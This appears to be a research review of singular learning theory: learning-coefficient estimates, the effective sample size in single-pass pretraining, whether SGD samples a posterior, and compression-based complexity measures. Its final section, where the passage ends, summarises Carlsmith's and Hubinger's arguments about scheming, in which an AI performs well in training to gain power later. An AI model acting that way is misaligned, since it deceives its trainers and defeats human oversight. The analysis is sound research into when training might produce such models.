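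Comparisons within one training run have some support, as long as the settings stay fixed. These settings include the units in which the sampler perturbs the weights, because the choice of units can change even the direction of a trend. Ji and colleagues mainly scaled perturbations by the size of the weights at the end of training. In those units, the Fisher trace of the third-layer MLP fell from 2.8 at initialization to 0.5 at the end. When they instead scaled perturbations by the size of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.12 to 0.5.

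The units also affect comparisons between components. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the 144 components' ranking by LLC estimate and their ranking by causal effect was 0.64 on the bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When Ji and colleagues perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

The evidence that the absolute values are accurate is much weaker. Errors in the toy network reached 17% even with hand-tuned settings at exact critical points, and for an unconverged language model there is no exact value to check against. Comparing models is harder still, because the same γ allows different relative movements in networks whose weights differ in size. None of these studies tested whether differences in estimates between language models correspond to independently measured differences in complexity.

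## What counts as sample size in single-epoch pretraining

Even exact learning coefficients would not be enough to determine which solution training favors, because the weight the theory gives to complexity relative to fit depends on the sample size n. In pretraining, which typically uses each example only once, it is unclear what n should be.

### The exchange rate between loss and complexity

Suppose one solution has a learning coefficient larger than another's by Δλ. To leading order, the posterior prefers the more complex solution only if its loss is lower by more than

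Δλ log n / n.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* solves the same condition for the sample size n. The posterior switches to the more complex solution once n/log n exceeds Δλ divided by the loss gap.

For a run of 10¹³ tokens and a Δλ of 10⁵, log n is 29.9, so the simpler solution's total advantage is about 3 million nats, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token. It loses that advantage if it predicts worse by one nat on one token in 3.3 million. Chinchilla's data term, the estimated extra loss from stopping training short, was 0.075 nats per token, about 250,000 times as large as the per-token advantage.

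### One pass over the data

The posterior at sample size n weights all n examples equally, regardless of order. In single-epoch training, each gradient is computed on new examples, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of the population loss. Training never minimizes the empirical loss on a fixed dataset. An early example's influence on the final network depends on the learning rate when it was used and on all the later steps.

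One option is to let n be the number of examples seen so far, so that it grows during training as it would in Bayesian updating. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does this, multiplying the batch size by the number of steps, but describes the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem. The number of examples cannot be the whole answer, because progress in training also depends on the learning rate, which a posterior does not have. In the earlier example with loss w²/2, ten steps of size 0.1 took w from 1 to 0.35. With steps of size 0.05, reaching about the same point takes twenty steps, and therefore twice as many examples at the same batch size.

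The theory also assumes independent examples, but tokens in a document depend on each other. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, call this "a severe theoretical weakness" in applying the theory to language. For the pretraining loss, they suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the context window as one data point. Some training pipelines do feed in chunks independently, though people don't write text in independent chunks. Extensions to dependent data usually require ergodicity, which means that averages over one long sequence approach averages over the whole distribution. Natural language probably violates this requirement.

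### Tokens, sequences and steps

Counting sequences instead of tokens hardly changes the break-even gap, provided the loss is also measured per sequence. A sequence of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 times the loss of an average token, so n is divided by 4,096 and every loss gap is multiplied by 4,096. Their product stays the same, and only the logarithm changes. The table uses the same Δλ of 10⁵ and assumes batches of 1,024 sequences.

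| What n counts | n | log n | Break-even gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10¹³ | 29.9 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sequences of 4,096 tokens | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 21.6 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Optimizer steps | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 14.7 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tokens seen after 1% of the run | 10¹¹ | 25.3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first three rows describe the same posterior, because the marginal likelihood is the same integral in any units. Switching from tokens to sequences lowers Δλ log n by about 830,000 nats and raises the remainder of the free energy formula by the same amount. The theorem bounds that remainder as n grows but does not guarantee that it is small. Here it can easily be a quarter or a half of the leading term, so the break-even gap is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

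Mixing units causes a much larger error. Hoogland and colleagues count contexts in n but average the loss over the tokens in each context, whereas Chen and Murfet sum it. With contexts of 4,096 tokens, averaging gives a break-even gap of 9 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, about 4,000 times too large for the ordinary posterior, because it in effect tempers the posterior with β = 1/4,096.

The expected advantage of a better solution adds up over tokens whether or not they are independent, but the sampling noise averages out more slowly if they are correlated. Suppose two solutions have the same population loss, but one is better at source code and the other at prose. Their log-likelihood ratio is then correlated across tokens in the same document. If the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, 10¹³ independent tokens produce noise of about 320,000 nats, a tenth of the 3 million nats that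 a Δλ of 10⁵ corresponds to. A correlation of only 0.01 between tokens in the same sequence raises the noise to about 2 million nats, which makes the per-token average as noisy as it would be with 240 billion independent tokens. The sample size that determines the noise can therefore be much smaller than the one in the break-even formula.

### Gradient noise as a temperature

Another candidate for n comes from gradient noise. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) notes that several studies assign stochastic gradient descent (SGD) a temperature proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size.

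Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 shows how this works. Each step moves the estimate w a fraction η of the way towards the mean of the current batch, which makes w a weighted average of past batches, with exponentially less weight on older ones. The variance of w settles at η/(B(2 − η)). The plain average of n examples has variance 1/n, so SGD does as well as an average over

n = B(2 − η)/η

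examples. For B = 100 and η = 0.01 that is 19,900, whether the run has used a million examples or a trillion. If the learning rate instead falls as 1/k, where k is the step number, w is exactly the average of all the examples so far and the effective n is the full count. In this model, the learning-rate schedule determines how much of the data counts.

With more than one parameter, the effective n depends on the direction. Near a minimum and for small steps, it is about 2B/(ηh) along a direction with curvature h. With the same settings, it is about 20,000 for a curvature of 1 and 2 million for a curvature of 0.01.

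The noise also penalizes a different kind of complexity from the one λ measures. For a realizable model, the variance of the gradient noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, so SGD spreads equally far in every direction, while a posterior is narrower in steeper directions. The noise raises the expected loss by η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian. One direction with curvature 100 therefore adds as much loss as 100 directions with curvature 1, although λ is 1/2 in the first case and 50 in the second.

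Cullen and colleagues describe SGD as formally sampling from a Gibbs posterior, assuming small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset and noise that varies slowly with the weights. They give a temperature proportional to η/(nB), but the extra factor of 1/n does not fit their updates, which use the average loss. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) shows that even on an exactly quadratic loss with equal noise in all directions, the variance of SGD is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times that of the Gibbs distribution, or twice as large when ηh = 1. In real networks, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise depends on the weights, is far stronger in some directions than others and often has heavy tails.

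In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured a temperature instead of assuming one. They trained small image classifiers at fixed learning rates for 1.6 million steps, or about 4,000 passes over the data. For each learning rate, they recorded the average training loss U and estimated the entropy S of the distribution of weights. They defined the temperature T as dU/dS, the value at which the observed weights minimize U − TS. Since the minimization holds by definition, the experiment tested whether such a temperature exists and rises with the learning rate.

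It did in a network too small to fit all the training data. In a larger network, the temperature fell to zero at low learning rates, because a solution that fits every example leaves no gradient noise. A language model in pretraining resembles the smaller network, since it cannot fit all its data. But it makes only one pass through the data, with a changing learning rate, and nothing suggests that its weights have time to reach equilibrium.

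### The weight on the data in LLC estimates

LLC estimators have their own effective sample size, nβ. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 22, Chen and Murfet used 10, and Urdshals and colleagues used 30 for Pythia models of various sizes. With the loss averaged over tokens, an nβ of 30 gives the data the weight of 30 tokens, a small fraction of one 2,048-token context. Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n would make nβ about 3 × 10¹¹ for a run of 10¹³ tokens.

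Such small values of nβ limit the estimates, because each estimate is nβ times an average rise in loss. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so unless sampling makes the network worse than that, the estimate cannot exceed about 325 at nβ = 30, or 108 at nβ = 10. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list these unrealistic values among the method's problems. At these settings, the method could not detect a difference of 10⁵ between the coefficients of two solutions.

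### Whether training samples from a posterior

No value of n is known to make gradient descent equivalent to a Bayesian posterior, and in some simple cases no value can. In the earlier model with mean w³ − 3w + 3, the gradient at the worse minimum, w = 1, is zero for every data point, so SGD has no noise there and never leaves. A sampler that adds its own noise would eventually escape.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that such differences come from the order of two limits. Taking the noise to zero first and then the training time to infinity gives ordinary gradient descent in small steps, which stays in whichever basin it reaches. The reverse order gives the zero-temperature posterior, which concentrates on the best solutions overall.

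In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that a local posterior does emerge late in training. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the LLC affects how easily the weights move through a region. Within a region of constant LLC, their steady state is a tempered posterior, with a temperature proportional to a diffusion coefficient D. To test this, they trained many small networks on a toy dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and SGLD landed in each. The raw frequencies differed, but after a correction based on D, the KL divergence between them was only 0.009.

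The correction includes an adjustable length scale ξ, chosen by comparing SGD's actual distribution with the one the theory predicts. D is ξ raised to the power 2 − 2λ/d_s, where d_s measures how fast training reaches new parameters. For the ResNet18 tested, with λ = 72 and d_s = 0.57, changing ξ by 1% changes D by a factor of 12. The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not explicitly cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models.

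*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) shows that the equilibrium picture can fail even near a minimum. In its one-parameter example, the curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch, with mean h and variance Γ. The usual approximation treats SGD as diffusion in continuous time and predicts a finite spread of weights if ηΓ < 2h, where η is the learning rate. The exact condition is ηΓ < h(2 − ηh). With η = 0.1, h = 5 and Γ = 80, the approximation predicts a stable distribution, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially.

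They find that the variance along nearly flat directions keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, and their experiments on vision and language networks showed a clear split between these directions and the confined ones. This is a serious problem for applying singular learning theory to SGD, because the singular theory's predictions differ from those of the regular theory precisely when some directions are flat. By their formula, the variance along a direction with curvature h takes on the order of 1/(2ηh) steps to level off, where η is the learning rate. After 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the variance is still growing along directions with curvature below about 0.0005. By contrast, a posterior based on 10¹³ tokens, with a prior of width 1, would constrain directions with curvatures down to about 10⁻¹³.

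SGD may still generalize much like a posterior if low-loss regions consist mostly of solutions that generalize well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this by comparing gradient training with random sampling from all the networks that classify the training set perfectly. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and learned from 30, 300 or 600 small images of digits or clothing. Gradient training's advantage in test accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew. This could explain why an earlier study with at most 32 examples found random sampling clearly worse, while another with much more data found it as good or better. But two methods with the same accuracy may still find different solutions, and pretraining datasets are far larger than 600 images.

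Other work finds that SGD's preference for flat solutions differs from the posterior's. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, in a model with two valleys, SGD prefers the flatter valley more strongly than it would at equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that SGD ends at a single point, as gradient descent without noise does, unless the labels are noisy. With noisy labels, the weights look like samples from a thermal equilibrium for a while, but according to the paper, they probably also collapse to a point eventually.

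Agreement with a thermodynamic law is also weak evidence for posterior sampling. Earlier researchers derived one such law by analogy with an ideal gas and confirmed it to within about 3% for an image classifier. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows that the law follows from a symmetry of the training dynamics, whether or not the weights have a Gibbs distribution.

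The same caution applies to learning in stages. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, agents in a simple maze moved through three phases, with average LLC estimates of 28, 126 and 329, while their regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell. A posterior would also move from simple to complex solutions as n grows, but deep linear networks learn one component after another under plain gradient descent, without sampling. Comparing the number of examples at each transition with the break-even formula would be a more precise test, although gradient descent never made the transition predicted for the posterior in the toy network that compresses six inputs.

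### Hundreds of billions of parameters

The free energy formula describes the limit where n goes to infinity while the number of parameters d stays fixed, but developers usually increase both. A network with 500 billion parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla, so it is no closer to the limit than Chinchilla was.

If λ grows in proportion to d, the complexity term λ log n/n does not become negligible at larger scales. With λ equal to 1% of d, the term is 0.015 nats per token for this network, and it rises slowly with log n if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. A difference Δλ equal to 1% of d therefore still matters as models and datasets grow together, while a fixed Δλ of 10⁵ matters less and less.

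The formula's remainder is also a problem because it is bounded in n but can grow with d. Suppose each of the 500 billion parameters has a curvature of 10⁻⁶ and a normal prior with variance 1, centred on the optimum. Without sampling noise, the exact complexity term is (d/2) log(1 + 10⁻⁶n), or 4.0 × 10¹² nats at n = 10¹³ tokens. The leading term, (d/2) log n, is 7.5 × 10¹² nats. The error stays constant as n grows, consistent with the theorem, but at 10¹³ tokens it is 0.35 nats per token, more than four times Chinchilla's data term.

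### Repeated data and reinforcement learning

When a network sees the same data several times, the number of tokens processed exceeds the number of independent samples. For four passes over 2.5 × 10¹² tokens, the posterior has n = 2.5 × 10¹², which gives a break-even gap of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token for a Δλ of 10⁵. Counting every copy as a new sample lowers the gap to 3 × 10⁻⁷ and amounts to setting β = 4. The sampling noise is also twice that of 10¹³ independent tokens, because each pass repeats the same fluctuations. With many passes, training comes closer to minimizing a fixed empirical loss, as the theory assumes, but it then favours solutions that fit this particular training set, and these may not have the lowest population loss.

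In reinforcement learning there is no fixed dataset, because the agent generates its own data and its behaviour changes as it learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* counts each trajectory, one complete attempt at the task, as a sample. To evaluate a different policy on old trajectories, it weights each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is about 14,000. With weights this extreme, a few trajectories can dominate the average, and the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of trajectories.

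The weight of fit relative to complexity is also arbitrary in reinforcement learning, because rewards have no natural unit. Suppose the maze agents' estimates of 126 and 329 were exact learning coefficients and the two policies differed in regret by 0.01. The posterior would switch to the better policy at about 252,000 trajectories. Doubling every reward would lower that number to about 118,000 without changing the task or the optimal policy.

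## Complexity measures that do not require convergence

Some complexity measures require neither an optimum nor a limit. They measure how much information it takes to reproduce a network or its training, usually to within an accuracy fixed in advance. They therefore apply as well to a network stopped halfway through training as to a finished one.

### The volume around a checkpoint

Scherlis and Belrose define the local volume of a checkpoint v as the probability that a random initialization lands in a neighbourhood of v where the network behaves similarly. The neighbourhood consists of the points that can be reached from v in a straight line along which the behavioural divergence stays below a cutoff ε, usually 0.01 nats. The negative logarithm of this probability is a code length, so a smaller volume means a more complex network. Measuring volume with the initialization distribution keeps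 it finite even if some weights have no effect.

To estimate the volume, they draw a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In N dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. A sample average is correct in expectation, but nearly all of the true average comes from directions so rare that no practical sample includes one. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a million axes, half of length 1 and half of length 0.1. Almost every random direction gives r ≈ 0.14, but a ball of the same volume would have radius 0.32, so a typical estimate of the volume is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

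Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using the averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores to sample flat directions more often. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so the method that gives the larger volume is the more accurate one. The estimate is a reliable lower bound on the volume, but nobody knows how far it is below the true value.

For Pythia-31M, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a code length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in the usual format takes only 32 bits per parameter, so either the estimate is still much too low or the initialization distribution is a poor code for trained weights.

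Comparisons between similar networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of them "poisoned" by an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume. The volumes differed even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume became the smaller of the two at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. In Pythia-31M, the volume dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly.

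The volume of Pythia-31M scaled with the cutoff roughly as ε^(N/2), as it would in a regular model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that behavioural divergence is less singular than the loss, or that the Gaussian prior hides the flat directions. The estimator could also be responsible. In the earlier strip example with loss w₁², the area scales as ε^(1/2). But along any direction not exactly parallel to the strip, the distance r to the boundary scales as ε^(1/2), so that direction's contribution r² scales as ε. Getting the correct exponent requires sampling directions almost parallel to the strip, and in millions of dimensions a random sample would miss them. The observed scaling is therefore weak evidence that every parameter matters.

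### Compression within a loss tolerance

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to compression with a theorem about two-part codes, which first describe one distribution from a finite grid and then use it to encode the data. A grid point has a short code if a large volume of parameters produces nearly the same distribution. A finer grid fits the data better, but each point takes more bits to specify, and the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. The total length then exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by λ log n to leading order, as in the free energy formula. The proof assumes independent data, a realizable model and a positive minimum probability for every outcome, so it doesn't cover a half-trained language model.

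For a single network they offer a less formal argument. Rounding the weights to a grid of spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume about h^d. If a cell has to fit inside the set of parameters with excess loss below ε, whose volume is about ε^λ, the number of bits per weight is roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Comparing volumes doesn't guarantee a fit, because a small cell can still stick out of a long, thin set.

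Urdshals and colleagues took checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels. They recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. This measurement does not require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the number of levels rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with R² of at least 0.98. Other limits on the loss increase gave curves of similar shape.

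The fit is weaker support for the LLC than it appears, because both quantities rise during training and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. The formula also gives too few bits per weight. The coarsest grid in the experiment has three values, or 1.6 bits, but at ε = 0.5 even the largest possible coefficient, d/2, gives only half a bit. An LLC estimate of a few hundred gives about a ten-millionth of a bit for the largest model. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is also about three times Chinchilla's two excess-loss terms combined, so a compressed model that passes the test may have lost much of what it learned in training.

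The other compression methods gave less regular results. Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones and measured how small these could be within the same tolerance. Networks with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but for Pythia-6.9B the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight produced the expected trend, but noise of a fixed size did not show it clearly, probably because the weights change in size. Removing attention heads changed the loss too erratically for a comparison.

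### Prequential code length

A prequential code encodes each example using the network's prediction just before training on it. The receiver starts from the same initialization, decodes the example, makes the same update and is ready for the next one. The total length is

−Σ log p_{t−1}(x_t),

where p_{t−1} is the network after t − 1 examples. For a Bayesian learner this sum is exactly the free energy F_n, because the marginal likelihood is the product of successive predictions. For a network trained by gradient descent it is still a valid code length, with no assumption about convergence or realizability. In single-pass training every batch is new, so the code length is the area under the training loss curve and costs nothing extra to compute.

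Most of that length describes the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected length into the entropy of the data and the accumulated KL divergence between the true distribution and the network. Researchers commonly isolate the network's share by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area under the loss curve and above the asymptotic loss.

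If Chinchilla's loss followed the scaling law's data term B/D^β throughout training, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss would be β/(1 − β) times the final data term times the number of tokens. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, this gives a rough estimate of 61 billion nats, or 1.25 bits per parameter. The area grows as D^0.63, whereas an excess loss of λ/n would make it grow only as λ log n. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, measured this area for Pythia checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count.

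The area gives more weight to late improvements. A fall in loss of 0.01 nats per token adds 10 million nats to the area if it happens after a billion tokens, and 10 billion nats if it happens after a trillion. A late drop in loss from lowering the learning rate would count in full, even if it came mainly from reducing noise in the weights.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give two reasons why this area is not a rigorous code length for the network. First, it is the difference between two upper bounds, and such a difference need not be an upper bound. Second, even if a program of that length exists, it is not guaranteed to run in reasonable time.

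The prequential code length is harder to compute when training repeats data, because the network has already seen most of its examples. The usual approximation divides the data into blocks and predicts each block with a network trained only on the earlier ones. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 blocks for 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They defined the regret as the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on its training data. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights.

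Part of this correlation follows almost directly from how the regret is defined. It adds up the losses of earlier networks on unseen examples and subtracts the final training loss, so it is close to a sum of generalization gaps.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights. The theorem requires the network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would if it knew the inputs, the data source, the training algorithm and the final weights. Networks that underfit do not meet this condition. In a set of 99 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, three with training accuracy below 25% had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. Language models in pretraining are far from fitting their data exactly, so the theorem may not apply to them either.

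*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for fine-tuning because it needs no explicit code for the model. However, the resulting code length depends on the learning algorithm.

### Requential codes and bounded learners

Requential coding produces a message whose length does not include the entropy of the data. A teacher network trains on real data, while a student trains only on samples that have the teacher's distribution. At each step, the student generates a long list of candidates from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce, and the message only identifies which candidate to train on. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits per step, so the total is small if the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly at any step, whether or not it has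 converged.

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. The requential code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code, and the final codes used less than 4 bits per parameter. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes. If the teacher's checkpoints already exist, measuring the code length takes about a third more computation than ordinary training.

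The code describes the student, which may differ from the original network. The code also never gets shorter, because it includes information that the student later forgets. Its length would therefore not reflect any simplification like the one Hoogland and colleagues inferred from falling LLC estimates, whereas the local volume could in principle grow again.

Finzi and colleagues (2026) use both codes to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected code length of the data. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the expected code length is the time-bounded entropy. A short program can produce the output of a secure random number generator, but no fast program can predict it, so the output has almost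 no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy.

This definition allows for training that stops before convergence, since the best use of a fixed computing budget usually leaves some structure unlearned. Finzi and colleagues tested it on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules. One rule produced patterns that a language model learned almost at once, another produced apparent noise that it never learned, and a third produced structure that it kept learning as training continued. Only the third had high epiplexity. Prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones but ranked similar datasets in much the same order. Epiplexity is defined for a dataset and a computing budget, so it doesn't measure the complexity of a particular checkpoint.

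### Generalization bounds from compression

A network with a short code cannot have memorized much of a large dataset, and compression bounds turn this into a guarantee about generalization. They are related to the PAC-Bayes bounds in λ, but use the length of an actual code. Early bounds for language models treated whole documents as data points. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), this left so few data points that only heavily compressed models, which wrote poor text, had meaningful bounds. Treating each token as a data point extended meaningful bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

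The 2025 bound of Finzi and colleagues holds for networks of any quality and for dependent tokens. Let C be the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a negligible term. With high probability, the expected loss of the compressed network exceeds the original's training loss by at most

C log(vocabulary size) + s√C + √(2C) + the loss added by compression,

where s measures how much the loss varies between tokens. The last term containing C comes from mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, which prevents unlimited losses.

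With 20 tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,000 and s = 0.28, the terms containing C add up to 2.1 nats at 4 bits per parameter and 0.7 nats at 1 bit. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so both bounds are informative. Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bounds on Pythia models compressed to 4 bits, nearly all of them at intermediate checkpoints. Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds with requential codes of around 1 bit per parameter. Their bounds improved with scale because the code length grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

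The guarantee covers a fresh next token after each context in the training data, not new documents. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) states that such bounds apply to the compressed network and may not hold for the original. In single-pass training, the loss on the next batch estimates the loss on fresh data far more accurately than any of these bounds. The bounds are more useful for explaining why the generalization gap is small, or when it should grow. In one experiment with 100 million tokens, Qiu and colleagues' bound was lowest after about one pass and rose with further passes.

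### A toy network stopped halfway

These measures can give different results even for a network with two weights. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with normal noise of variance 1. The input x₁ is always 1 or −1, while x₂ is 1 or −1 in one example out of 100 and zero otherwise. Both true weights are 1. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 new examples. The calculation ignores sampling noise.

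After 693 steps, the network has learned the common input, but w₂ is only 0.5. The excess loss is 0.00125 nats. The table compares this halfway point with step 5,000 and with a run that reaches the same weights at half the learning rate. The local volume uses a standard normal prior and a cutoff of 0.001 nats. The rounding precision is log₂(1/h), where h is the coarsest grid spacing at which rounding both weights in the worst direction raises the loss by at most 0.001 nats. The requential student lags behind its teacher, so it does not reach the halfway weights until step 1,678.

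| Measure | Halfway | Step 5,000 | Halfway, slower run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local volume, as a code length (nats) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Rounding precision (bits per weight) | 3.65 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| Prequential area above the current loss (nats) | 364 | 513 | 715 |
| Requential code length (nats) | 213 | 257 | 420 |
| Requential code per 1,000 examples (nats) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The exact coefficient under behavioural divergence is 1 in every column, so it cannot distinguish the networks at all.

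The nearly finished network is more complex than the halfway one when measured by local volume, but only because its weights are further from the centre of the prior. The network is linear, so the neighbourhood has the same size and shape at every checkpoint.

Rounding reverses the order because the loss still slopes at the halfway point, so an unlucky rounding of w₂ raises the loss more than it would near the minimum. The difference grows from 0.16 to 1.4 bits per weight when the tolerance shrinks from 0.001 to 0.00001 nats. In a large network, rounding moves some weights uphill and others downhill, which should cancel much of this effect.

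The two training codes assign about twice as much complexity to the slower run as to the faster one, although both runs end with the same weights. The codes mostly measure how inefficiently gradient descent uses the examples. Over the 69,300 examples before the halfway point, the total log loss of its predictions was 451 nats higher than that of the true weights. For a Bayesian learner with the same prior, the difference would be about 9 nats.

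A compression bound depends on the code length per example, shown in the last row. The halfway network is more complex by this measure, because the number of examples grows faster than the code length as training continues.

### The choice of scale and coordinates

Every fixed-scale measure depends on a choice of scale, and that choice can change which network ranks as more complex. Let w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1. Network A has excess loss 5,000w₁², and network B has (w₁² + w₂²)/2. At a tolerance of 0.01, A's low-loss region is about a tenth the size of B's, so A is the more complex. At a tolerance of one millionth, A's region is about nine times the size of B's, so B is the more complex. The learning coefficients are 1/2 for A and 1 for B, which matches the ranking by region size only at tolerances below about 0.00008.

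The exact coefficient has this problem too, because using it amounts to choosing an infinitely small tolerance. For a Bayesian learner, it seems better to base the tolerance on the sample size, with ε ≈ 1/n, as in the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that would be about 7 × 10⁻¹³ nats. The experiments used tolerances of 0.01 and 0.5 nats, and Scherlis and Belrose ran into rounding errors at a cutoff of 10⁻⁶. The practical measures therefore describe much coarser features than the posterior could distinguish.

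The measures also depend on how the network stores its weights. Suppose the toy network stores v = w₂/10, also initialized from a standard normal distribution, and multiplies it by 10 when predicting. The network can compute the same functions, and λ is still 1. But the local-volume code length becomes 7.4 nats both halfway and at step 5,000. Gradient descent now learns the rare input as quickly as the common one, so the prequential area for a finished run falls from 513 nats to 266.

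For the volume and the training codes, this dependence is partly justified. The change of coordinates also changed the initialization and the path of gradient descent, which affect what a network learns from limited data. If one transforms the initialization distribution and the updates along with the weights, the probability of a given region and the loss curve stay the same. This justification does not apply to rounding, because the rounding grid has little to do with training.

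Without the limit, we also lose theorems that connect λ to other ideas of simplicity. Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove one in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* for Solomonoff's distribution, which gives a string a high probability if many short programs produce it. They show that, for independent data that satisfy Watanabe's conditions, his free energy formula is also an upper bound on the code length under this distribution, up to a bounded remainder. A volume at a single tolerance has no comparable guarantee for every large n.

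Part of their proof holds at every sample size, not only in the limit. They construct one program that assigns any string of data a probability within a factor of about 5 of the model's marginal likelihood. This step requires a computable model whose probabilities vary smoothly and stay above a positive minimum, but it does not require realizability or an optimum. The proof needs Watanabe's conditions only to replace the free energy with λ log n.

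A half-trained language model does not meet those conditions at its checkpoint, so using a fixed scale there gives up little. The more serious loss is that a fixed scale, unlike λ, does not predict how complexity changes with the sample size. Measuring the volume or the compressed size at many tolerances would recover some of that information and show whether the complexity ranking of two networks reverses within the range that matters.

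## Whether simplicity arguments about scheming survive early stopping

Some AI safety researchers use simplicity to predict which goals training will give an AI system, and λ is one candidate measure of that simplicity. Their main worry is scheming, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three requirements for scheming: the model understands that it is in training, its goals extend beyond the current training episode, and it seeks reward to gain power. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and was trained with standard methods.

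In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls scheming "deceptive alignment" and considers it the default outcome. He compares a schemer with two kinds of aligned model, one that has the intended goal built in and one that aims to find out what its trainers want and do it. He assumes that all three behave perfectly in training, so which one emerges depends on inductive biases, which lead training to one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

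### The simplicity argument by premises

In terms of singular learning theory, the argument has four premises.

1. Several internal solutions, including a schemer, reach nearly the same training loss.
2. When losses are nearly equal, training favours the simplest solution.
3. The kind of simplicity that counts is a low λ, or a large volume in parameter space.
4. By that measure, a schemer is simpler than a model with the intended goal.

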